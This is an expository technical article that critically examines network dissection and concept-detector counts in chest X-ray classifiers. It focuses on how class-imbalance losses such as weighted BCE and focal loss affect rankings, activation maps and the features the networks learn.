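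The team suggest that an enlarged heart is an easy signal to pick up. That seems plausible, since a network can spot unhealthy X-rays fairly well by checking for the most visible abnormality. But weighting must have helped for a different reason than the one they give for pneumonia. Only 8.86% of CheXpert studies have the label "No Finding", and CheXpert is twice the size of the NIH dataset, so unhealthy images were almost certainly the majority. If "unhealthy" was the positive label, β was below 1 and the weighting made healthy images count for more. Perhaps a network that is penalized more for misclassifying healthy X-rays needs more specific evidence of disease, but the experiment doesn't test this.

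Other networks predicted the severity of COVID-19 in the BrixIA images. BrixIA divides the lungs into six regions and gives each a score from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 18. Networks that predicted the six regional scores had more detectors than networks that predicted only the total, possibly because the regional scores indicate roughly where the disease is.

Pretraining had a larger effect than weighting the loss. The severity networks were pretrained on either CheXpert or ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. For every loss, pretraining on CheXpert produced many more detectors, and the gain was largest for networks trained on the total score alone. Weighting the loss added more detectors, mainly for consolidation, but only in networks pretrained on CheXpert. Networks pretrained on ImageNet learned the concepts poorly whether or not the loss was weighted.

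The team wanted to know whether severity scores alone can teach a network the patterns of chest disease. Pretraining on CheXpert makes this harder to determine, because the network has already been trained on labels for consolidation and pneumonia and may have learned its detectors from them. The networks pretrained on ImageNet are therefore a better test.

The team also tracked two severity networks, one from each starting point, as they trained on the regional scores. In both, the trained versions had more detectors than the initial one. Detectors for consolidation and ground-glass opacity (a hazy whitening of the lung) became more common, while detectors for less relevant concepts such as the left lung became rarer. This is the study's best evidence that the training target itself shapes what the units respond to.

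### What the boxes and the concept list leave out

The original version of network dissection, for photographs, used 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes. Zhou and colleagues warn that even with these, it misses units that respond to something without a label, such as the corner of a room, or to something narrower than the label, such as the leg of a wooden chair. With 14 concepts, the method could leave hundreds of clinically meaningful units in a chest X-ray network uncounted. For example, a unit that responds to the thin edge of a collapsed lung would probably have a low IoU with a box drawn around the whole pneumothorax.

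A unit can also overlap a pneumonia box without responding to the infection, because the box contains ribs, blood vessels and some healthy lung as well. Even a perfect outline wouldn't make "pneumonia" a purely visual concept. Irvin and colleagues call it a clinical diagnosis, and say they included it to represent images that suggested a primary infection. On X-rays it often appears as consolidation, so a "pneumonia detector" may well respond to white patches in the lung, whatever their cause.

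Large findings are also easier to match by accident. If a unit's mask covered 5% of the area of images showing the earlier finding, which covers 20% of an image, but did so at random positions, the mask and the box would on average overlap on 1% of the image area and together cover 24%. The IoU would be 0.042, just enough for the unit to count as a detector. For a nodule that covers 1% of the image, the same unit would score about 0.008. So a unit that responded to an unrelated sign of severe illness could count as a detector of an enlarged heart, but would be unlikely to count as a detector of a nodule.

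Khakzar and colleagues made this a little easier by changing which images the sum includes. Zhou and colleagues include every image with a labeled concept of the same category, so a unit meant to detect cats scores lower if it responds to dogs. The chest X-ray version includes only images that contain the concept itself, so a false alarm on another image lowers the unit's score only indirectly, by using up part of its 0.5%.

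Zhou and colleagues checked their labels by asking crowd workers whether a unit's label described the image patches that most strongly activated the unit. For the last convolutional layer of one network, 71% of the votes on network dissection's labels were positive, compared with 91% for labels that people had written. The chest X-ray study has no comparable check by radiologists.

### Does a comparison between two networks cancel the errors?

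Khakzar and colleagues emphasize comparing networks, which answers some of these objections well. They used the same images, boxes and list of concepts for both CheXpert networks, so coarse boxes or a short list can't by themselves explain why one had 100 detectors and the other 65.

The cut-off is a more serious concern because it can change which network has more detectors. Suppose three units in one network have IoUs of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.06, and three in another have 0.03, 0.03 and 0.15. At a cut-off of 0.04, the first network has three detectors and the second has one. At 0.10, the first has none and the second still has one. Zhou and colleagues found that the order of their networks stayed the same at different cut-offs, which is reassuring, but they were comparing different architectures and training tasks on photographs. Two chest X-ray networks that differ only in their loss may differ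 less, so their order could change more easily. Counts at several cut-offs would show whether it does, but the 2021 study gives them at only one.

A more serious problem is that a network can spread a concept over several units. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated how much this matters with the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. They applied a random rotation $Q$ to the layer's activations, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. No information is lost, because a later layer can undo the rotation. If the original network computes $g(f(x))$, then

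$$g\left(Q^{T} Q f(x)\right) = g(f(x))$$

Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The team also retrained the upper layers of a similar network twice, reaching 51.9% accuracy with the original units and 51.7% with rotated ones.

One unit in a chest X-ray classifier might respond to drains and another to the edge of a collapsed lung. If we replaced these units with their sum and their difference, a linear model could recover "drain" just as easily, but each new unit would respond to both things and overlap less with either.

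The gap between 100 and 65 therefore has two possible explanations. The weighted loss may have made the network encode more about disease, or it may have concentrated the same information in fewer units per concept, so that more individual units passed the cut-off. Fitting linear probes to both networks would help distinguish these explanations, but Khakzar and colleagues didn't fit any. They concluded in 2021 that the weighted loss made the model more interpretable, which fits either explanation. The claim that such losses make networks encode more pathology holds only if the first explanation is correct.

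Other training choices can have a similar effect on the number of concept detectors. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors dropped considerably. They suspect that batch normalization lets the network rotate its representation more easily as it learns. A change in the loss could conceivably do the same.

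Chance could also explain some of the difference between the two losses, because Khakzar and colleagues report only one count for each and no repeated runs. Zhou and colleagues retrained one network three times from different random weights and got similar numbers of detectors each time, which suggests that a gap as large as 35 is unlikely to be noise. But their network classified scenes, so their result doesn't show how much the count varies for DenseNet121 on chest X-rays. Units can also be near-copies of one another, so a small change in training might add or remove a dozen detectors of the same concept.

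Replications by other groups are hard to find. The closest follow-up, a 2022 comparison of four losses by Khakzar and colleagues, shares several researchers with the first study. It also used a looser count, which included any strongly activated patch that touched a box.

### Whether the detectors affect the output

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) says that part of a network represents a concept only if the part is active when the concept is present, and removing or manipulating the part changes the concept's role in the prediction. Network dissection tests only the first condition.

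He finds even that evidence weak. The best IoU in the photograph examples from the method's inventors is around 0.3, and they don't explain their cut-off of 0.04. In the network with the most detectors, 37 units matched "airplane". He also cites a follow-up experiment in which removing units had little effect on overall performance and lowered performance on the affected class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. From this he infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm.

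The low IoUs result partly from the 0.5% threshold, as the earlier arithmetic showed, so they are weaker evidence against the method than he suggests. His inference about the airplane units is also doubtful. If 37 units carry much the same information, removing one may do nothing because the other 36 compensate, while removing all 37 could have a much larger effect. Still, the counts of 100 and 65 don't answer his question about function.

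Khakzar and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection with a step they call semantic attribution. For a given X-ray, they calculate how much each unit contributes to the output, pick the unit that contributes most, and look up which concept it detects, if any. To measure the contribution they use integrated gradients, a method that scales an activation up from zero to its actual value and adds up its effect on the output along the way. For the activation $a_k^i$ of unit $k$ at position $i$, this gives

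$$s_k^i = a_k^i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha a_k^i)}{\partial a_k^i}\, d\alpha$$

The contribution of the whole unit is the sum of the absolute values $|s_k^i|$ over all positions.

In the last convolutional layer, this becomes much simpler. If the output is a weighted sum of the averaged feature maps, as in the formula for $z_c$, the gradient is constant and a unit with non-negative activations contributes

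$$\sum_i |s_k^i| = |w_k|\,\bar f_k$$

This is exactly how far the output would move if someone set the unit to zero, so semantic attribution in this layer measures an effect on the output. It ignores the direction, though, so a unit that lowers the severity score can rank as high as one that raises it. It also doesn't show which of the things a unit responds to produced the effect. If a consolidation detector also responds to tubes, its contribution includes both.

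The team applied this to a severity network that they had pretrained on CheXpert and trained with a weighted loss. In each of their examples of severe COVID-19, the unit that contributed most was a consolidation detector. That makes clinical sense, but the examples are few. The team didn't run the same analysis on the two CheXpert classifiers, so we don't know whether the additional pneumonia detectors contributed anything to the weighted network's pneumonia score. If those detectors contributed little, that could explain why AUROC didn't improve.

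### Experts who name the units themselves

Researchers can avoid a fixed list of concepts by showing an expert the images that activate a unit most strongly and asking what they have in common. Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018), in *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, did this with four networks trained only to detect whether a piece of a mammogram contained cancer. Two radiologists and a medical physicist examined units from the last layers, and the team compared their descriptions of 134 units with the standard vocabulary for reporting mammograms. Many descriptions matched terms in that vocabulary, such as masses with spiky edges or distorted tissue. One unit responded to the pectoral muscle, which a fixed list might have omitted because it isn't a sign of cancer. Some units had no clear connection with cancer, and others responded to both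 masses and calcifications.

The choice of units matters because no expert can examine all of them. In *DeepMiner*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018) selected 60 of the 2,048 units in their network's last layer by influence, which they define as a unit's highest activation on an image multiplied by its weight for the predicted class. A radiologist and a medical physicist examined these units, and for 45 of them at least one of the two could name what the unit responded to. Because the units were selected by influence, the named ones do affect the output, much as in semantic attribution. Influence also helped to explain why the network had classified a benign mass as malignant, since the most influential unit responds to calcified blood vessels, a harmless finding.

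The names experts give to units are less repeatable than an IoU, and they can depend on how researchers present the images. In *Interpretable Vertebral Fracture Diagnosis*, Engstler, Keicher and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognize broken vertebrae on CT scans and picked the ten units, out of 512, that were most often active in fractured vertebrae. Two clinical experts could explain seven of them, mostly as responses to the upper and lower surfaces of the vertebra, where severe fractures cause visible changes. But the overview images all came from fractured vertebrae, so the experts couldn't tell from them whether a unit would respond to the same surfaces in a healthy spine.

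This study also trained networks on a smaller dataset, with 254 fractured vertebrae instead of 1,246, and the units in these networks had no recognizable patterns. The difference also showed in AUROC, which was 0.845 with the small dataset and 0.962 with the large one on the same test set. AUROC varied more between the five training runs with the small dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.091 compared with 0.009.

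## NIH chest X-rays, 2022: four losses, similar scores, different features

The 2021 CheXpert comparison used two networks and one weighted loss. A year later, Khakzar and colleagues presented a larger comparison at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. They trained sixteen networks on the NIH images, combining four losses with two architectures and two tasks. Based on this comparison, they claim that imbalance losses make networks encode more pathology, even though AUROC and AP are similar. Theory predicts the similar scores, but the feature measures are much harder to interpret.

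### Four losses in one formula

For a finding with label $y_i$ (1 or 0) and output $p_i$ on image $i$, all four losses have the form

$$L = -\sum_i \left[w_+\, y_i \log p_i + w_-\,(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

Only the weights differ. In the table, $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative training images for the finding.

| Loss | Weight of a positive, $w_+$ | Weight of a negative, $w_-$ |
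|---|---|---|
| BCE | $1$ | $1$ |
| Weighted BCE | $\frac{N_-}{N_+ + N_-}$ | $\frac{N_+}{N_+ + N_-}$ |
| Focal | $\alpha(1-p)^\gamma$ | $(1-\alpha)\,p^\gamma$ |
| Class-balanced focal | $\frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{N_+}}(1-p)^\gamma$ | $\frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{N_-}}\,p^\gamma$ |

Weighted BCE gives positives and negatives the same total weight. With 1,000 positives and 80,000 negatives, each positive has a weight of 0.988 and each negative 0.012, a ratio of 80 to 1. A positive therefore counts about as much as it does under plain BCE, and the loss balances the two groups by reducing the weight of each negative.

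This version of weighted BCE balances positives against negatives within each finding, but it doesn't make rare findings count for more against common ones. Under plain BCE, recognizing hernias perfectly could lower the mean loss by only about a thirtieth as much as recognizing infiltration perfectly. Under the weighted loss, a network that ignores the image does best by always predicting 0.5, which gives a mean loss of $2\pi(1-\pi)\ln 2$ for a finding with a share $\pi$ of positives. That is 0.0028 for hernia and 0.20 for infiltration, so recognizing hernias perfectly can now lower the mean loss by only about a seventieth as much.

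*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) introduced the focal loss for object detectors, where nearly every candidate region is background and these easy negatives made up most of the loss. For a network output $p$, the factor $(1-p)^\gamma$ for positives, or $p^\gamma$ for negatives, shrinks the weight of examples that the network already classifies well. Khakzar and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 2 and $\alpha$ to 0.25, which multiplies positives by 0.25 and negatives by 0.75. A positive image with an output of 0.1 then weighs 0.25 × 0.9² = 0.2025, and a negative with the same output weighs 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.0075, so the positive weighs 27 times as much. At an output of 0.5, the positive weighs only a third as much as the negative, because the two $\gamma$ factors are equal and $\alpha$ favours negatives.

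The class-balanced loss comes from Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*. They argue that additional images of a class add less and less, because new images increasingly resemble old ones. Suppose all possible images of a class fill a space of volume $N$, and each training image covers a volume of 1. If the earlier images cover $E_{n-1}$ of the space, the next one lands on covered ground with probability $E_{n-1}/N$. The expected covered volume, which they call the effective number of samples, is then

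$$E_n = 1 + \frac{N-1}{N}E_{n-1} = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Each image gets the weight $1/E_n$. A $\beta$ of 0 means no re-weighting, and as $\beta$ approaches 1 the weights approach those of inverse frequency. The chest X-ray study used 0.9999, so the effective number can't exceed 10,000. For 1,000 positives it is 952 and for 80,000 negatives it is 9,997, which gives a ratio of about 10.5 to 1 instead of 80 to 1. The label counts of the whole NIH dataset give these ratios:

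| Finding | Positives | Weighted BCE | Class-balanced factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 19,871 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Effusion | 13,307 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Pneumothorax | 5,298 | 20 | 2.4 |
| Pneumonia | 1,353 | 82 | 7.9 |
| Hernia | 227 | 493 | 45 |

The networks trained on only part of the images, which would make the values in the last column somewhat higher. The class-balanced factor has almost no effect on common findings. Unlike weighted BCE, it favours rare findings over common ones, because its formula gives a positive hernia label 38 times the factor of a positive infiltration label.

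Cui and colleagues assume the same $N$ for every class because they have no way to estimate it separately. This assumption is less natural for chest X-rays than for a dataset of animal species, because the "negatives" for hernia include healthy chests as well as every other disease.

### Why the ranking should stay the same

Let $\eta$ be the true probability that an image with a certain appearance shows the finding. If $w_+$ and $w_-$ are constants, the output that minimizes the expected loss for such images is

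$$p^* = \frac{w_+\,\eta}{w_+\,\eta + w_-(1-\eta)}$$

Under plain BCE, this is $\eta$ itself. Under weighted BCE with 2% positives, the weights stand at 49 to 1, so a true probability of 0.10 becomes 4.9/(4.9 + 0.9), or about 0.84. On the scale of log-odds the change is the same for every image:

$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} + \log\frac{w_+}{w_-}$$

An ideal network could make this change by adding 3.9 to the constant $b_c$ in its final layer, without altering a single filter.

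The focal loss is more complicated because its weights depend on the output. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that the output that minimizes it is generally not the true probability. They also found a formula that recovers the true probability from the output. With two classes and the factor $\alpha$ added, it becomes

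$$\frac{\alpha\,\eta}{(1-\alpha)(1-\eta)} = \frac{h(p^*)}{h(1-p^*)}, \qquad h(v) = \frac{v}{(1-v)^\gamma - \gamma(1-v)^{\gamma-1}\,v\log v}$$

Their proof shows that the loss preserves the order of the classes for one image. AUROC depends on the order of the images for one class, and the preservation of that order also follows from the two-class formula. When $\gamma$ is 2, $h(v)$ increases with $v$, so the right-hand side increases with $p^*$, and an image with a higher $\eta$ always gets a higher output. The same argument works for class-balanced focal loss, with its own ratio of weights in place of $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$.

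Solving these equations for a finding with 1,600 positives among 80,000 training images, which is 2%, gives the ideal outputs:

| Loss | True probability 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCE | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Weighted BCE | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Focal | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Class-balanced focal | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

The outputs increase from left to right in every row, so all four losses put the images in the same order. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* proves that no scoring rule has a better ROC curve than ranking by $\eta$. AUROC and AP depend only on the order, so on a given test set both should be the same for all four losses. The shift differs between findings, but this doesn't affect the average scores if researchers compute each metric for each finding separately before averaging. *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025) adds that neither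 AUROC nor the scoring rule that maximizes it depends on the share of positives. In this ideal case, then, class imbalance causes no ranking errors for an imbalance loss to correct.

With an $\alpha$ of 0.25, the ideal focal output reaches 0.5 only when the true probability is 0.75, so at a cut-off of 0.5 an ideal focal network would have lower recall than one trained with BCE. Khakzar and colleagues write that recall rises as the positives get more weight, but they don't give recall figures or a cut-off.

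### How real networks depart from the ideal

Balancing a training set by duplicating positives or dropping negatives changes the ideal outputs in the same way as weighting does, so studies of resampling can test the theory. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models for ten clinical prediction problems, covering more than 600,000 patients, after balancing the classes 1:1 in *Tipping the Balance*. The median change in AUROC was −0.002 for duplicating positives and −0.004 for dropping negatives. It was −0.01 for SMOTE, which also changes the inputs because it creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones. Brier scores got clearly worse. In one model for undiagnosed diabetes, dropping negatives raised the Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184 but left AUROC at 0.83.

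The one notable exception was low blood sugar in intensive care, where dropping negatives raised a random forest's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered the area under its precision-recall curve from 0.22 to 0.19. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes a similar overall pattern in a study of 1,566 prediction models from four health databases. Random resampling generally didn't raise AUROC, and it made the models overestimate risks.

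These models used measurements and patient histories, while an image network has to learn its features from pixels. The ideal argument assumes that the network can produce any output for any appearance and has enough data to find the best one. A real network may be unable to match $\eta$ everywhere. The weights then influence where it makes errors, which can change the ranking.

Wang and colleagues' 2017 results may be an example. Weighted cross-entropy raised AUROC markedly for cardiomegaly and pneumonia but barely changed it for infiltration, even though every finding got the same ratio of weights because they pooled all the labels in a batch to calculate them. They introduced the weights because their network had difficulty learning from positive images. They trained for about 10,000 steps of 80 images each, or roughly ten passes through their training images, while Khakzar's group made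 fifty. Perhaps training stopped before the unweighted network had learned much about the rarer findings. With one run per loss, the differences could also be due to chance.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues showed that networks often miss the ideal output in practice. They trained networks of several sizes on two sets of small photographs, ten times per setting, and applied their formula, which corrects the probabilities of a network that has reached the minimum of the focal loss. The formula improved calibration on the larger dataset but worsened it for a large network on the smaller one. It was also less effective for more complex networks and smaller training sets. The team suspect that large networks overfit the labels and become overconfident. A chest X-ray network trained on a few hundred hernia cases could have the same problem, although these experiments measured calibration and provide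 little evidence about ranking.

Researchers still use imbalance methods to try to improve scores. *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026) describes a competition entry that used an imbalance-aware strategy to improve recognition of rare findings. The entry ranked first by mean AP on the public leaderboard of the development phase, but that ranking doesn't isolate the strategy's effect. Pedreira, Fernandes and Zanchetta instead train the ranking directly on a subset of the NIH images, then refine it in a second training stage.

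### Sixteen networks

Khakzar and colleagues started from two networks pretrained on ImageNet, ResNet50 and T-DenseNet. ResNet50 ends in a grid of 7 by 7 cells. They made T-DenseNet by removing the last two blocks of a DenseNet, so it ends in a 28 by 28 grid, which suits small findings such as nodules better. They trained every network for 50 epochs (passes through the training images) with identical settings apart from the loss.

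The networks predicted individual findings in the multi-label task, but only had to separate healthy images, labeled "No Finding", from all others in the binary task. Wang and colleagues count 60,412 images without findings among the 112,120, so 46% are unhealthy and there is almost no imbalance to correct. Weighted BCE gives an unhealthy image only 1.17 times the weight of a healthy one. The class-balanced factor is practically the same for both classes, which leaves an ordinary focal loss without $\alpha$.

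The binary task is a poor test of losses designed for class imbalance but a useful check on noise. In this task, weighted BCE is close to plain BCE multiplied by one half. The team used the Adam optimizer, which scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients and so largely cancels this factor. Training the binary network with weighted BCE is therefore almost the same as training it with BCE a second time. The team reports no repeated runs or error bars, so comparing these two networks gives the best available idea of how much the measures vary by chance.

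The paper reports AUROC and AP only as bars in a chart and calls the differences between losses marginal. Readers can't tell from the chart whether the score for a rare finding changed by 0.02, but the overall result matches the theory. The average predicted probabilities rose substantially under the imbalance losses. For a finding with 2% positives, we would expect such a rise from the table of ideal outputs even if the features stayed the same.

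### Do the heatmaps match the pathology?

The team argue that the higher probabilities reflect better features. Their evidence starts with class activation maps. They scaled each map to values between 0 and 1 and compared it with the radiologist's boxes using two measures. Writing $m_i$ for the map's value in cell $i$, $B$ for the box and $|B|$ for its area, these amount to

$$\text{IoBB} = \frac{\sum_{i\in B} m_i}{|B|}, \qquad \text{IoR} = \frac{\sum_{i\in B} m_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

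IoBB stands for intersection over bounding box and, like recall, measures how much of the box the map fills. IoR, intersection over the detected region, resembles precision and measures how much of the map's total lies inside the box. Both use the map's values directly, so the result doesn't depend on a cut-off. (In the 2017 paper by Wang and colleagues, IoBB means the opposite, because they divide by the area of the box that the program detected.)

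| Task and network | Measure | BCE | Weighted BCE | Focal | Class-balanced focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-label, T-DenseNet | IoBB | 0.2105 | 0.2836 | 0.1855 | 0.2753 |
| | IoR | 0.2951 | 0.2252 | 0.3223 | 0.3141 |
| Multi-label, ResNet50 | IoBB | 0.2700 | 0.3447 | 0.2915 | 0.2839 |
| | IoR | 0.2401 | 0.2060 | 0.1845 | 0.2375 |
| Binary, T-DenseNet | IoBB | 0.2661 | 0.2765 | 0.2129 | 0.2458 |
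| | IoR | 0.2123 | 0.1999 | 0.2064 | 0.1956 |
| Binary, ResNet50 | IoBB | 0.3159 | 0.3505 | 0.2516 | 0.3409 |
| | IoR | 0.2084 | 0.2021 | 0.2042 | 0.1955 |

IoBB rises in 8 of the 12 comparisons with BCE: all four for weighted BCE, three for class-balanced focal loss and one for focal loss. IoR falls in 10 of the 12, except with focal and class-balanced focal loss on the multi-label T-DenseNet. The results are therefore less uniform than the team's summary of an increase in IoBB with a decrease in IoR.

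A higher IoBB and a lower IoR don't show that a map matches the pathology better. A map with the value 1 everywhere would have a perfect IoBB of 1 and an IoR equal to the share of the image that the box covers. Suppose a box covers 10% of an image, and the map averages 0.25 inside it and 0.08 outside. IoBB is then 0.25 and IoR is 0.26. Adding 0.1 to every cell raises IoBB to 0.35 and lowers IoR to 0.18, although the network is no better at finding the disease. The team report no chance level for either measure.

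Dividing IoBB by IoR gives the map's total relative to the area of the box, so the table allows a rough estimate of where the maps changed. It is rough because it treats averages over many images as if they came from one. For the multi-label networks, compared with BCE:

| Loss | T-DenseNet, inside box | T-DenseNet, outside box | ResNet50, inside box | ResNet50, outside box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
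| Weighted BCE | +35% | +94% | +28% | +55% |
| Focal | −12% | −22% | +8% | +51% |
| Class-balanced focal | +31% | +20% | +5% | +7% |

With weighted BCE, activation increased more outside the boxes than inside on average. These averages don't support what the team wrote in the caption to its example images, that the additional activation appears "primarily in areas where the pathologies exist". On the ResNet50, weighted BCE added about six times as much activation outside the boxes as inside. If the boxes cover about 10% of the image, an even spread would have added nine times as much outside, so the added activation would still be denser inside the boxes, though by less than in the original map.

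Because each map is scaled by its peak, IoBB can also rise when the peak drops, even if the network responds no more strongly to the rest of the box. For example, if a map has a peak of 10 and a value of 3 elsewhere in the box, the 3 becomes 0.3 after scaling. If the peak drops to 6 and nothing else changes, the 3 becomes 0.5.

Both IoBB and IoR rise in only one of the 12 comparisons, class-balanced focal loss on the multi-label T-DenseNet, where IoBB rises by 0.065 and IoR by 0.019. In the binary near-repeat on the same architecture, IoBB differed by 0.010 and IoR by 0.012, so the IoBB gain looks larger than noise and the IoR gain only slightly larger. Both measures fall in three comparisons, all from the binary task.

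The averages also combine findings that class activation maps locate with very different success rates. In the most lenient setting of the 2017 localization test by Wang and colleagues, the maps located 99% of enlarged hearts but only 16% of nodules. An average over such findings may mostly reflect a few large ones.

### Counting patches that touch a box

The other half of the evidence is a count of pathology-related concepts, using a method inspired by network dissection. For each unit in the last layer, Khakzar and colleagues set a threshold so that a share $q$ of the unit's activations across the dataset exceeded it. They set $q$ to 1% for T-DenseNet and 4% for ResNet50. In each image with boxes, they counted every connected patch of cells above the threshold that overlapped a box as a pathology-related concept.

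They counted these patches in two ways. The "disjoint" count includes every such patch, so a unit with two separate patches in a box counts twice. The "unique" count includes each unit at most once per image. They divided both totals by the number of images.

| Task and network | Count | BCE | Weighted BCE | Focal | Class-balanced focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-label, T-DenseNet | Disjoint | 217 | 259 | 226 | 263 |
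| | Unique | 141 | 157 | 143 | 163 |
| Multi-label, ResNet50 | Disjoint | 562 | 641 | 585 | 546 |
| | Unique | 328 | 441 | 570 | 390 |
| Binary, T-DenseNet | Disjoint | 280 | 287 | 291 | 292 |
| | Unique | 165 | 169 | 170 | 171 |
| Binary, ResNet50 | Disjoint | 363 | 542 | 586 | 567 |
| | Unique | 278 | 386 | 414 | 400 |

The team say that handling imbalance "consistently" increases the number of concepts, which holds for 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is class-balanced focal loss on the multi-label ResNet50, which has 546 disjoint concepts, compared with 562 for BCE. Some of the gains are tiny. On the binary T-DenseNet, the unique count rises from 165 to between 169 and 171, and on the multi-label T-DenseNet, focal loss adds only 2.

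These numbers aren't comparable to the 100 and 65 detectors on CheXpert, which had to pass an overlap test over the whole dataset. Here a unit gets credit in any image where one of its patches touches the box, even at a corner. It doesn't have to respond to the same finding twice, and a patch that covers most of the chest counts as much as one that fits the box.

Such a lenient rule produces high counts by chance. ResNet50 has 2,048 units in its last layer, and each exceeds its threshold in 4% of all cells. A box that covers a tenth of the image contains about 5 of the 49 cells. If the active cells were scattered at random, each unit would have an 18% chance ($1 - 0.96^5$) of at least one active cell in the box, and about 380 units would count as concept detectors for that image. The two ResNet50 networks trained with BCE have 328 and 278. Real activations cluster, which should lower the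 chance level, while larger boxes would raise it. The team report no such baseline, which they could have obtained by moving the boxes to random positions or exchanging them between images.

The threshold is set separately for each unit, so every unit has the same total number of active cells under every loss. The counts can therefore rise because more active cells fall on disease, or because the same number of cells is spread over more images. A unit with four active cells in one box adds 1 to the unique total. If those four cells were in boxes on four different images, the unit would add 4, even though it would be no more selective.

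The results for the multi-label ResNet50 trained with focal loss fit this second explanation. Its disjoint count is only 4% higher than with BCE, but its unique count is 74% higher. A unit that touched a box did so with an average of 1.7 separate patches under BCE and 1.03 under focal loss. The number of patches in boxes hardly changed, but they were spread over more units and images. On the same network, class-balanced focal loss lowered the disjoint count by 3% and raised the unique count by 19%. On T-DenseNet, however, weighted BCE and class-balanced focal loss raised the disjoint count by about a fifth and the unique count by less. Spreading over more units and images therefore can't be the whole explanation, though fragmentation of larger patches could contribute.

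### How much of the difference is noise?

The largest relative increase in the disjoint count, from 363 to 586, was on the binary ResNet50, where the classes are almost balanced. Even weighted BCE, which is nearly the same as BCE on that task, raised the disjoint count by 49% and the unique count by 39%. If the BCE and weighted BCE networks are close to repeated runs, a difference of about 110 unique concepts can arise on ResNet50 without any change in how the loss treats imbalance. On the multi-label ResNet50, weighted BCE raised the unique count by 113 and class-balanced focal loss by 62, so neither increase clearly exceeds that variation. The increase of 242 with focal loss does, but unlike the other two, it came with hardly any additional patches.

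On T-DenseNet, the near-repeat differs by only 4 unique concepts, while the multi-label gains are 16 for weighted BCE and 22 for class-balanced focal loss. These gains look more trustworthy, though a single pair of networks is weak evidence of how much noise to expect.

The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. In all four combinations of task and architecture, the network trained with BCE has the lowest unique count. If the losses made no difference and each of the four networks were equally likely to come last, the probability of this would be $(1/4)^4$, or 1 in 256. It seems likely that training with BCE leads to fewer units touching the boxes, though this may not be because the network encodes less pathology. The result also includes the binary task, where two of the three alternative losses differ from BCE mainly in giving less weight to easy examples.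 Some of the effect may therefore come from the focus on hard examples and have little to do with imbalance.

The team report only totals, but results for individual findings would help, because an effect of imbalance should be larger for pneumonia, with 82 negatives per positive, than for infiltration, with fewer than 5. Hernia, the most imbalanced finding, can't be checked this way because the NIH dataset has no hernia boxes. The team also state that a different $q$ would change only the absolute counts, not the comparison, but they show no counts for other values. They published their code, so another group could test this claim and train several networks per loss.

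Other work makes it plausible that balancing the training data changes how a model behaves even when its scores don't improve. *The Effect of Balancing Methods on Model Behavior in Imbalanced Classification Problems* measured how important each input is and how the output changes with it, before and after balancing, and found significant changes. Some of these may be the upward shift in outputs that theory predicts, because a plot of the average output against an input moves when all the outputs do.

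Behaviour can also change for the worse. In *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, Hackstein and Bender (2025) argue that imbalance makes networks rely more on accidental cues in the rare class, because a few examples are not enough to determine which features matter. A weighted loss gives those examples more weight but adds no new ones. If most pneumothorax patients in the training set have a chest drain, the weighting could strengthen a network's response to the drain as easily as its response to the collapsed lung. The drain usually crosses the area inside the radiologist's box, so activation on the drain would count as a pathology-related concept.

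## Whether re-weighting changes the features or only the final layer

Khakzar and colleagues' counts of units in the last convolutional layer suggest that imbalance losses change the features. But such a loss can also change only the final layer, which turns the features into a score for each finding. That would raise the predicted probabilities of rare findings without changing any concept detector. Most experiments on this question used photographs or handwritten digits. They suggest that re-weighting has a strong effect early in training that can fade later, though few measured the features directly.

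### Cats, dogs and weights of up to 256 to 1

A model that is too simple to fit its training data must misclassify some training images, and how the images are weighted influences which ones. A large network can often classify all its training images correctly, so this trade-off doesn't arise.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained a convolutional network for 1,000 epochs on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected the share of test images the network labeled as dogs. By the end, that share had no clear relation to the weights.

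Networks trained with different weightings also largely agreed on individual images. The team trained nine networks with different random seeds for each of 17 weightings and took a majority vote within each weighting. On average, 82% of the 17 votes agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of single networks that differed only in their seed. Voting removes much of the random variation and should raise agreement by itself, so the weights may have had slightly more effect than this comparison suggests.

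Two common training choices, L2 regularization and batch normalization, preserved more of the effect of the class weights. L2 regularization adds a penalty for large network weights to the loss. A residual network with batch normalization still showed an effect of the class weights after 1,000 epochs, and the effect vanished when the team removed batch normalization. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not preserve the effect, although people often use it for the same purpose as L2 regularization.

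Byrd and Lipton also created a real imbalance by removing images of one class. This shifted the predictions towards the larger class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not shift them back. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not make the weights matter much more, because the network could still fit all the labels, including the wrong ones.

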